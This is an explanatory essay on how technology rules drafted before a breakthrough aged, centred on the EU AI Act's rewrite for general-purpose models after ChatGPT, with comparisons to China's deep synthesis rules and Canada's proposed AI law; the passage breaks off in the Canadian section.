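# Technology rules written just before a breakthrough, and how they aged

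## What does it mean for technology to overtake a rule?

On 25 November 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and two ministries signed binding rules on "deep synthesis", their term for software-generated text, images, audio and video. Five days later OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that officials at the regulator soon judged the new rules insufficient, and by April 2023 they had published draft rules for generative AI.

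Legislatures and regulators write technology rules with existing products in mind, and the products keep changing after the text is final. Usually this does no harm. Occasionally, though, a change the drafters did not foresee causes a rule only months or years old to miss the conduct they wanted to reach, or to burden people they never considered. This has happened in biotechnology, telecommunications, computing and artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's legislators had to rework their AI Act, a general law on AI, partway through negotiations because models like the one behind ChatGPT did not fit the original design.

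A rule has more than one date, so its timing needs care. The Chinese regulator adopted the *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) on 3 November and posted them on its website on 11 December, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. ChatGPT appeared after the drafting had closed but before any company had to comply. In larger laws, years can separate political agreement from the day the duties apply, and the technology can change at any point in between.

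Technology usually overtakes a rule through the way people use it, rather than through its invention alone. *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (Kaminski, 2021) borrows from the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel the idea of an "imagined regulatory scene", meaning the typical people, tools and behaviour that lawmakers picture when they write a rule. When people use a technology in a way that shifts the forces in that scene, the rule can stop serving its goal even though its wording has not changed. ChatGPT fits this account rather well. OpenAI had released GPT-3, the language model ChatGPT descends from, in 2020. The scale of use was new in late 2022, when ChatGPT gained a million users within five days by OpenAI's count, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025).

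### Four kinds of legal problem

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses examined disputes over railways, computers, genetic testing and in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and found that the same few problems recurred. They arise when a technology lets people do something they could not do before. An electric can opener needs no new law because it only saves time on a task people could already do.

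Sometimes a new activity needs its own rules. Railways endangered workers and the towns they ran through, and cars needed traffic rules. Rules can also encourage a new technology, as when governments required health insurers to cover IVF.

Technology can also make it unclear how an existing law applies. Before IVF, and leaving adoption aside, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. IVF allowed these to be two different women, so a rule giving custody to the "mother" no longer had a clear meaning. Careful drafting can prevent only some of this uncertainty. A drafter who worries whether "vehicle" includes roller skates can add a list. But, as the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued, any clear word can become unclear if the world changes in ways the drafter did not imagine.

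New technology can also make a rule fit badly. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers conduct its makers did not mean to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct they did mean to cover. Bennett Moses illustrates both with two imaginary inventions and the lawyers' stock example of a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban would cover a silent, clean "bubble car" that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, though there is no good reason to keep it out, and might miss a noisy, polluting "hover car" that flies over the grass. Lawmakers always accept some misfit in exchange for a rule that people can follow, but a new technology changes that balance after the rule is written.

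Finally, a rule is obsolete when the reason for it has gone. A California statute of 1872 treated the child of a wife living with her husband as indisputably his unless he was impotent. This sensibly avoided speculation when paternity was hard to disprove. Litigants were using blood tests by the 1930s, and in 1980 the legislature changed the rule to let such tests count. Some American states had protected the open range by letting farmers claim for damage by stray cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. Once barbed wire made fencing cheap, farmers fenced large tracts, and the statutes no longer kept the range open.

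This sorting affects how much blame a law's drafters deserve. They are at fault if the law was muddled from the start, but may at most have been slow to respond if technology muddled it later. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) covers much of the same ground but treats as a separate question which institution has the authority, competence and legitimacy to update the law. Two rules with identical flaws can age very differently depending on the answer.

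### Acting early and acting late

Lawmakers face a problem whether they regulate a technology early or wait for it to settle down. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and others now call it the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know the harms, but "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

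*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. Collingridge concluded that people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and at little expense, and undo it without much loss.

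Croy objects that ease of correction costs money too, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some forecast. Some technologies are also more predictable than others. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to predict than those of the car in 1908. Both points apply to legislation. A statute that an agency can amend in six months is easier to correct than one that needs a new vote in parliament, but it provides less certainty and democratic control. How much flexibility is worth having depends on how fast lawmakers expect the technology to develop.

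Since 1980, technology has proved easier to control than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites pollution, where control lagged behind the spread of dirty cars and then largely caught up. One reason is that new machines often do harm in familiar ways. Engineers can predict what comes out of an exhaust, for example, even when the engine is new. The article also lists risks that have proved harder to manage, including those from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI seems to be an example.

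Collingridge's dilemma is often confused with the pacing problem, but they have different causes. The pacing problem, a label that the legal scholar Gary Marchant and his co-editors put in the title of a 2011 book, is that technology changes faster than legislatures and courts do. Collingridge's dilemma comes from missing knowledge, so it would remain even if legislatures could act immediately. Passing a law sooner eases the pacing problem but can aggravate the dilemma, because the law rests on less evidence.

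People who accept all this still disagree about what to do. In 2016 the US Department of Commerce asked for views on internet-connected household devices. Privacy advocates wanted binding requirements immediately, while IBM answered "Wait and see" (Chander, *Future-Proofing Law*, 2017). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the case for restraint further. It argues that the law should not try to keep up with technology at all, because forecasts of technology are unreliable and early laws are open to biased enforcement and to capture by the industries concerned. This argument is strongest against rules that depend on a detailed forecast, and weaker against rules that target a known harm or that officials can easily correct.

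### What a rule attaches to, and how it draws its line

The regulatory target of a legal duty is the thing it attaches to, which may be a use, a product, a model or a company. A ban on vehicles in a park targets a product, while a ban on disturbing other visitors targets conduct and would deal correctly with both the bubble car and the hover car. The drafter must also define the target's boundary, and there are several techniques for doing so.

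Bennett Moses compares a law that requires anti-lock brakes with a law that sets a maximum stopping distance on a wet road and leaves the method to the manufacturer. With a little stretching, the example can show the main drafting choices alongside the technology-specific rule they are supposed to improve on.

| Drafting choice | Meaning | For car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-specific rule | Scope depends on a named technique, device or process | Every car must have ABS brakes |
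| Technology-neutral definition | Defines by function, purpose or effect and names no technique | Every car must stop within a set distance |
| Numerical threshold | A measured quantity above which a rule or a stricter duty applies | Cars above a set weight face a stricter test |
| Capability trigger | A duty applies when a system can do, or is expected to be able to do, a specified thing | Cars able to drive themselves face an extra test |
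| Delegated updating | The legislature lets another body change part of the rule without a new law | A road agency may revise the stopping distance |

Drafters often combine these techniques. A statute can define its subject neutrally, put a number in the definition and let an agency revise the number. None of the techniques guarantees that technology won't overtake the rule, and Bennett Moses doubts that neutral wording alone can cope with inventions nobody has thought of yet.

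Numerical limits have their own weakness, because legislators can base them on whatever product is in front of them. Five American states passed laws in 2017 to allow delivery robots on pavements, after lobbying by Starship, a start-up whose robot weighed about 40 pounds. Chander compares the laws' weight limits, which were 50 pounds in Virginia, 80 in three other states and 90 in Ohio. One Wisconsin legislator apparently reached 80 by doubling the weight of Starship's robot. A competitor's robot weighed slightly more than 80 pounds, so most of these laws did not permit it.

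Some rules apply to a technology based on what it can do, rather than on a proxy such as its weight. China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which Sheehan (2024) describes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, require companies to register algorithms that can sway public opinion or have "social mobilization capabilities". Somebody has to judge whether an algorithm has these capabilities, because no instrument can measure them the way a scale measures a robot's weight.

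Applying these techniques to AI requires a few more terms. A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust while processing examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference compute is the number of operations the trained model uses each time it runs. For language models, engineers often estimate about six operations per parameter for each fragment of training text, and about two per parameter for each fragment the finished model reads or writes. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, so by that estimate it used roughly 350 billion operations for each fragment of an answer. This is a tiny number compared with the operations used in training, but total inference compute grows with the number of users and the length of the work. Developers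 can also often get better results from the same model by letting it run for longer.

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products, so it fits awkwardly under any law that depends on a product's purpose. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or making purchases, with little supervision. Most current agents consist of a general-purpose model and software through which it can act. The model's developer, the company that builds the agent and the person who gives it a task may be three different parties, and a drafter has to decide which of them has the legal duty.

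### Four questions for every case

Rules on cattle fences and rules on AI have little in common, so a comparison needs fixed questions:

1. Did the rule still reach what its makers had aimed it at?
2. Did it catch things they had not aimed it at?
3. Who corrected it, by what route and how fast?
4. Were its duties still workable?

Whether a rule reaches far enough or too far depends on its aim, and a rule usually has several. The park ban may be meant to keep the park quiet, keep its air clean and help a councillor get re-elected, and an electric car affects each of these aims differently. The purpose lawmakers stated at the time is the least bad standard, though it is sometimes vague because they couldn't agree on anything more specific.

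Outdated rules are corrected at very different speeds. The federal rules of civil procedure that American courts drew up in the 1930s listed the papers and objects that one side in a lawsuit could demand from the other, and an amendment added computer data in 1970. California took about half a century to write blood tests into its paternity statute, while the Chinese regulator published a new draft in under five months. The method of correction also matters, because a court can correct a rule only when somebody brings a case, and its decision may apply to past conduct that people thought lawful at the time.

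A rule can cover the right people and still demand something they cannot do. Carriers of goods normally had to deliver to the customer's own premises, which was reasonable for carts but made little sense for trains. Enforcement can also fail. A ban on drugs in sport becomes much less effective once athletes can get a drug that no test detects.

Two biases can distort the answers. The better known is selection. People write articles about rules that failed, but almost never about rules that kept working when a new technology arrived. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses observes that most technological developments create no need for the law to catch up, since murder is murder whatever device the killer uses. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, made fun of a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a dispute over a butter churn because he could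 find no law about churns. A collection of famous failures therefore cannot show how often technology rules fail. It is more useful for comparing how well different kinds of drafting handled new technology.

Hindsight is harder to correct for, because a rule that courts rescued can look like a well-drafted one. Under an old exception to the ban on hearsay evidence, a business record could stand in for its absent author only if, among other conditions, it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computer systems constantly overwrite their entries, and courts received print-outs, often made for the trial, so the exception as worded no longer covered ordinary business records. Many courts altered it to admit the print-outs. With statutes, judges can often reach a similar result through purposive interpretation, which means reading the words in light of what the legislature was trying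 to achieve. A regulator who copied the wording of such a rule without having similar judges would be disappointed, so the wording needs to be tested as it stood before courts altered or reinterpreted it.

Hindsight can also make a surprise look like negligence. Before ChatGPT, Liu, Maas and colleagues warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* that early deepfake laws focused on forged images and video and might underestimate generated text. They turned out to be right, but legislators in 2019 had many warnings to choose from, and one good forecast does not show that legislators could have picked it out.

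## How was the EU AI Act rewritten when general-purpose models arrived?

The EU AI Act began as a law about uses of AI and was later extended to cover models. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The Council, where member states' governments vote, and the directly elected Parliament then amended the draft separately. The Council's compromise texts are written by its presidency, which passes to a different country every six months. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months after the proposal, when the Council had almost finished its position but Parliament had not. Negotiators from all three institutions later settled a common version in closed meetings called trilogues.

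### Where the 2021 draft failed

The Commission sorted AI by what people used it for. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Most duties fell on providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name. They faced strict duties for "high-risk" uses, light ones for systems such as chatbots, and almost none for anything else. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider had to assess its risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and verify that the system met the requirements.

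The Commission's original definition of AI was technology-specific, but it already covered ChatGPT. It defined AI as software that was made with any technique listed in Annex I and could produce outputs such as "content". The list opened with machine learning, including deep learning, which developers use to make language models. If a new technique had appeared, the Commission could have added it by a delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of an EU law unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

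If anything, the list was too long. It included statistical approaches and search and optimisation methods, so some ordinary software might have counted as AI.

General-purpose models were hard to regulate under the draft AI Act because whether a system was high-risk depended mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider had in mind and described in the instructions. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the concept to EU product safety law, where it works well for a product with one use. During the 2023 negotiations, the Brussels think tank Bruegel, in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, called the draft "a poor fit for foundation models", another name for large general-purpose models. Customers can adapt such a model to many uses, each with its own risks. A company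 that sold a model for general use had declared no use on the high-risk list, so it had no high-risk duties, however many people used the model for hiring or lending.

A firm might paste 300 applications for a job into a general chatbot and ask for the best twenty. The draft listed recruitment as a high-risk area, and the chatbot would plainly be an AI system. But if its developer sold it as a general assistant, screening applicants would not be its intended purpose. The draft did require providers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only if their systems were high-risk.

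The firm would probably have escaped the Act's duties too. Under Article 28, a user took on a provider's duties by changing the intended purpose of a system that was already high-risk. The article did not mention users who made a system high-risk by changing its purpose. Users' ordinary duties also applied only to high-risk systems. A court might have stretched another clause, about putting a high-risk system into service under one's own name, to cover the firm, but the wording gave little basis for doing so. The Act's one remaining duty, to tell people that they were talking to a machine, did not apply because the applicants were not talking to the system.

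The gap was narrower than this may suggest. A software company that built and sold a recruitment tool based on the same model was an ordinary provider with every high-risk duty. But those duties were hard to meet, because the company had to answer for training data that only the model's developer had seen.

Over the next three years, the duties of that developer changed at almost every stage.

| Date | Text | What the provider of a general-purpose model would have owed |
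|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | A notice to users, if it offered a chatbot |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency | Nothing binding |
| May 2022 | French presidency | Most high-risk duties, unless it ruled out high-risk uses or was a small or medium-sized firm |
| December 2022 | Council position | Some high-risk duties, once the Commission had worked out which and how |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Risk reduction, data checks, testing, documentation and registration |
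| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | Whatever a code of conduct contained |
| December 2023 deal and 2024 Act | Final rules | Documentation and copyright duties, plus testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and security for the most capable models |

### The Council exempts, then includes, then postpones

The first warnings came within months of the Commission's draft. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Risto Uuk (2026), who heads European policy at the non-profit Future of Life Institute, recalls that the institute and others told the Commission in August 2021 that the draft did not address general-purpose AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing also dates the first calls for regulation to that month. The warnings did not change the legal text or providers' duties.

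On 29 November 2021, Slovenia, which then held the presidency, addressed the problem in the first compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Under a new Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system did not by itself bring it under the Act. An explanatory recital added that such systems have no intended purpose in the legal sense. Anyone who used one for a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated product, would count as the provider.

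This solved half of the problem in the hiring example a year before ChatGPT, by making it clear that the firm with 300 applications would have become a provider, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's developer would have had no duties under the Act, although a recital said it should cooperate "as appropriate" with its customers. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* described the change as excluding general-purpose systems from the Act. It is hard to see how the firm could have complied, because it would have had to document a model it could not inspect.

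France held the presidency next and reversed the approach. Its text of 13 May 2022, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (Council of the EU, 2022), deleted Article 52a and put duties on the provider of a general-purpose system. If the system might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one, the provider had to meet the requirements on risk management, data, documentation, instructions, accuracy and security. France left out the requirements on logging and human oversight, presumably because these depend on how a customer sets the system up. The provider also had to check its own compliance, monitor the system after sale and keep its documentation for ten years.

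To solve the problem of intended purpose, the drafters told providers to replace that term with "possible use" as a high-risk system wherever it appeared in the borrowed requirements. This was simple but very broad, since a capable chatbot has some possible use in nearly every area on the high-risk list. The text also did not explain how a company could assess the risks of every use that anyone might think of.

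France provided two exemptions. The first covered providers that excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions, if they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider that learned of "statistically significant trends" of misuse had to act. The second fully exempted small and medium-sized firms. It would probably have covered Mistral, the French start-up that had eighteen employees when it became central to the dispute a year later.

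Business groups disliked the direction. Before the Council settled its position, the employers' federation BusinessEurope objected that broad rules for general-purpose systems contradicted the Act's risk-based approach. The Czech presidency, which followed the French one, found a compromise that delayed the rules. According to the press release *General Approach on AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2022), the governments agreed on 6 December 2022 that "certain requirements" for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses. The Commission would specify how in a later implementing act, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. Until it did, providers would have had no such requirements to meet.

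ChatGPT, released six days before the Council adopted its position, is very unlikely to have inspired this clause. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reports that earlier Czech drafts already contained it.

### Parliament makes the model a target

ChatGPT had a more visible effect in Parliament, which was still writing its position. In March 2023 the two members leading the work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. The conservative member Axel Voss objected that this would make many harmless activities high-risk. His objection was fair, since most of what people ask a chatbot to write has nothing to do with high-risk uses such as hiring, policing or credit.

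Parliament dropped the idea and targeted foundation models instead. It adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The amendments defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A new Article 28b set duties that providers had to meet before releasing a model, whether they sold it alone, built it into a product, offered it over the internet or gave it away under an open-source licence.

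The provider had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It had to vet its data sources, test the model with independent experts, limit energy use, document the model for customers and enter it in an EU database. A provider of generative AI also had to tell people that a machine had made the content, guard against illegal output, and publish a summary of the copyrighted training data.

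These duties did not depend on a model's intended purpose or on a possible high-risk use. Parliament reasoned, in a recital to the amendments, that customers lack control over how a developer makes a model and have little power to bargain for information about it. But the duties were demanding, and Parliament acknowledged in another recital that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still being developed. A Stanford study found that existing providers largely failed to meet the proposed requirements, often because they disclosed too little about their data and computing.

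### What the companies asked for

Much of the evidence on lobbying comes from *Byte by byte*, which Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of the industry, published just before the final deal. It is based partly on documents the group obtained from the Commission and the Swedish government through freedom of information requests.

The central request was to keep the 2021 design. At a meeting in March 2023, Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not … the technology", according to the minutes. OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before it released ChatGPT. The argument has some merit, because the company that deploys a system knows the setting and the people affected, while the developer mostly does not. Keeping the 2021 design would also have moved nearly all the legal work from a few large developers to their customers.

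After Parliament voted, the requests became more detailed. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when customers deployed them for high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to delete the references to independent experts. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the requirement to summarise copyrighted training data. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that set the three institutions' texts side by side and added a column of its own wording. On 13 October 2023, Microsoft was circulating a paper that argued for regulating only the most capable models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models.

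Companies also had far more access to EU policymakers than other groups did. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October 2023, of which 185 were with firms and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 such meetings, 84 with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics.

These numbers measure access, and influence is harder to establish. The final Act gives only mixed support to Corporate Europe Observatory's conclusion that large technology companies had largely prevented the rules on foundation models that it considered necessary. The negotiators dropped Parliament's demand for independent experts but kept a public summary of training data, against the wishes of Google, Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft had also wanted duties to disclose AI-made content to cover only images, audio and video, but the commentary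 *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* confirms that the adopted rule on marking synthetic content includes text.

European companies came closest to overturning the foundation-model rules. Mistral had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding. One of its founding advisers, the former French digital minister Cédric O, helped start an open letter against them that 150 companies signed. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had announced $500 million in funding. The French and German governments each hoped for a domestic rival to the American developers.

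### November and December 2023

By late October the trilogue negotiators were close to agreeing on two tiers, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. At a Council working group on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for these models. According to Taylor Wessing, they acted under pressure from their AI companies, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because they had nothing left to discuss. The three governments preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct, with no statutory duty behind it.

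The Commission offered a softer text on 19 November. It kept the tiers, replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", and asked providers to describe their models in short standard documents called model cards. The Spanish presidency expanded this into a fuller draft and sent it to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Every provider would have had to evaluate its model, document it, inform customers, respect copyright and make AI-generated output detectable. Extra duties applied to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The draft presumed that a model belonged in this group if its training had used more than 10^26 FLOP or it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

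Days before the last trilogue, France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Negotiators nevertheless reached a deal on the night of 8 December, after 36 hours of talks that *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls an unprecedented marathon. Parliament approved the deal on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to European Sources Online, the Council followed on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

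### The two tiers in the final Act

The adopted text defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider releases it. Uuk lists four duties for providers: writing technical documentation, giving the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopting a policy for complying with copyright law, and publishing a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models have only the copyright and summary duties, unless their model carries systemic risk.

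A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Chapter V, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*, also lets the Commission designate a model with an equivalent impact. Providers in this tier must also evaluate and adversarially test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

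The deal placed lighter duties on ordinary providers than the Spanish draft of ten days earlier, and it set the computing threshold ten times lower. The separate duty to evaluate a model now applied only to the upper tier. The number of business users became one factor for the Commission to weigh when it designates models.

### The job applicants again

Under the final Act, the developer of the chatbot in the hiring example has duties even if no one ever uses it for recruitment. The firm's position has also changed. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces a rule under which anyone becomes a provider if they change a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems. It also fixes the flaw in the 2021 wording, which required the system to be high-risk already.

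Article 6, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a copy of the adopted text, exempts some systems on the high-risk list, such as those that perform a narrow preparatory task, but never those that profile people. Ranking applicants by their CVs almost certainly counts as profiling, so the firm would have to manage risks, write documentation and complete a conformity assessment. If it had instead bought a product sold for recruitment, the seller would have these duties. The firm would mainly have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell applicants about it.

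This is better than the 2021 result, but it is still ambiguous. The definition of intended purpose still refers to what the original provider intended, so lawyers can argue over whether an employee who pastes in CVs has changed the product's purpose or merely misused it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, finds that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose AI are still harder to discern than those of other systems.

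The firm may also be unable to carry out these duties. The developer must normally help a new provider with documents and technical access, but Article 25 releases it from handing over documentation if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A firm that ignores such a warning could take on all of a manufacturer's duties with very little information about the product. No firm has had to test this yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

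### A new definition, for a different reason

The legislators also rewrote the definition of AI, mostly because they worried that it covered too much. To exclude traditional software, Slovenia's text required a system to determine how to reach its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Council's 2022 position dropped statistical methods and kept only machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge.

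Parliament then deleted the list of techniques, along with the Commission's power to amend it. The final wording, in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), names no technique and describes a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Every one of these versions covered language models. Parliament's version, adopted more than six months after ChatGPT's release, dropped "content" from its examples of what AI produces, and the negotiators put it back.

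Much of the 2021 design survived in substance:

- The Act still rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise its single market, with data protection as a second legal basis, and Gstrein and colleagues find that most of its provisions still concern product safety, standards and consumer protection.
- Duties still generally begin when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service.
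- The risk levels for uses remain, from banned practices down to uses with no specific duties.
- Intended purpose still decides whether most systems on the high-risk list belong there, and screening job applicants is still on it.
- Providers of chatbots still have to make sure that people know they are talking to a machine.
- The Commission can still amend the list of high-risk uses by delegated act.

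The Act adds rules for general-purpose models to its original structure, and the old test still governs most applications built on those models.

### Was Brussels blindsided?

Bruegel wrote in 2023 that the draft law "did not anticipate" ChatGPT, and Gstrein and colleagues write that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators. Uuk rejects the stronger claim that ChatGPT exposed an obsolete law and showed that regulators are always one product behind. In Uuk's account, published in July 2026, outsiders had identified the gap in the draft by August 2021, ChatGPT made it politically impossible to ignore, and the institutions then adapted the bill. Uuk is not a neutral witness, having helped shape the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk while working for one of the organisations that had warned of the gap.

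The Council's papers support Uuk on the dates and show that officials had not overlooked the technology. In November 2021, Slovenia's text already mentioned pre-trained models, question answering and "generative AI systems" that produce text. France drafted real duties for developers half a year before ChatGPT was released.

Legislators had done little about general-purpose models before ChatGPT. Uuk describes the Slovenian text as an early hint of a gap in the Act's structure, but the text in effect exempted the models' developers. The duties in the French text depended on possible high-risk uses and came with wide exemptions, and the Council then replaced them with a promise of later rules. Directly applicable duties for models, the two tiers and the EU-level AI Office that supervises them all came after ChatGPT. Legislators seem to have understood the legal problem early but misjudged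 how soon it would matter. The scale of use surprised them, much as Kaminski's account of technological disruption would predict.

They were also lucky that the bill was unfinished. If the Council and Parliament had agreed in the summer of 2022, the EU would have needed a new law to repair the Act. The Commission could have used its delegated powers to add techniques to the definition of AI and uses within the listed high-risk areas, but not to place duties on a product with no stated use. The legislature's ability to rewrite a bill during negotiations is therefore little evidence of how well a finished act can adapt.

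Even though the bill was still being negotiated when ChatGPT was released, the changes were slow. The political deal came a year after the release. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

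## How did other AI rules written before ChatGPT fare?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the EU could still rewrite its AI bill. China had signed its deep synthesis rules five days earlier. New York City had passed a law on hiring software but was not yet enforcing it, and Canada's Parliament was considering a general AI bill. The Chinese, New York and Canadian texts defined their subjects differently, and different bodies could amend them.

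| Rule | How it defined its subject | Stage when ChatGPT appeared | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's deep synthesis provisions | By technique and type of output | Signed, not yet in force | The internet regulator and partner ministries |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | By technique and output, with the strictly regulated group left to later regulations | Before the House of Commons | Parliament, then the cabinet through regulations |
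| New York City's Local Law 144 | By technique, output and role in a hiring decision | Passed in 2021, detailed rules still in draft | The City Council, and a city agency within limits |

### China adds a second rule

The Chinese rules already covered chatbots. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), quoted here in translation, define deep synthesis by technique, "such as deep learning and virtual reality", and by output, which may be text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. They list "question-and-answer dialogues" as an example.

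From January 2023, a chatbot provider therefore had to verify users' real identities, review what they typed and what the system produced, keep logs and act against false information. If the service could sway public opinion, the provider also had to register its algorithm and assess its security. Text from a "smart dialogue" service that imitated a person needed a conspicuous label if it might mislead the public.

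This breadth may have been partly accidental. Officials had been worried about deepfakes, mainly face swaps. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, proposed "deep synthesis" as a less alarming name and described many useful applications beyond deepfakes. Regulators adopted the name and a much wider definition. Sheehan thinks Tencent may have helped to widen the rule when it was hoping to soften it, though the regulators may have planned a broad scope anyway.

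The definition also covered software with little power to deceive, such as tools for enhancing images or changing the style of a text. Providers of these tools did not have to label everything conspicuously, but they still had to check identities and review content.

The regulators wrote a second rule because the first rule's duties fitted chatbots badly. As Sheehan explains, they had designed the first rule around deepfakes. Viewers of a forged video mainly need to know that it is forged, which they can learn from a label, but readers of a chatbot's answer cannot learn from a label whether the answer is true, and the label can disappear when someone copies the text. Officials also had new concerns about training data and about how many things one model could do. The first rule applied only to internet services, so it did not cover generative AI services that worked offline.

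The Chinese regulators' draft of April 2023 went too far the other way. It required providers to ensure that training data and output were "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could guarantee. It also gave providers three months to retrain a model after discovering unlawful content. After a month of public comment, the regulators dropped that deadline and softened the accuracy requirement. The final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), calls for "effective measures" to increase accuracy. It exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

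The regulators issued the final text on 13 July 2023, three months after the draft, according to Zou and Zhang (2025) in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*. The new rule took effect on 15 August and added duties to use lawfully sourced training data, respect intellectual property and train the workers who tag data. It refers providers to the deep synthesis provisions for labels on images and video, and to the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms for registration. Its definition covers models that can generate content, without naming any technique.

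Regulators then made registration stricter without changing the rule's wording. Sheehan reports that during 2023 they began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which made registration resemble licensing. A draft standard published that October would have required acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts and less than 4 percent objectionable content in each training dataset. This kept the duties up to date, but companies could no longer tell from the rule what they had to do.

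### Canada leaves the key term blank

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also proposed to rewrite privacy law. The bill's definition of AI listed neural networks, machine learning "or another technique", and it mentioned systems that generate content, so ChatGPT clearly qualified.

The main duties, however, applied only to "high-impact" systems, which the bill defined by criteria the cabinet would set later. Nobody could tell whether a general chatbot would qualify, even if a firm used it to rank job applicants. A government paper of March 2023 allowed at least two years after the bill's passage for writing the regulations and bringing the law into force. Critics objected that Parliament was voting on a law without knowing whom it would regulate.

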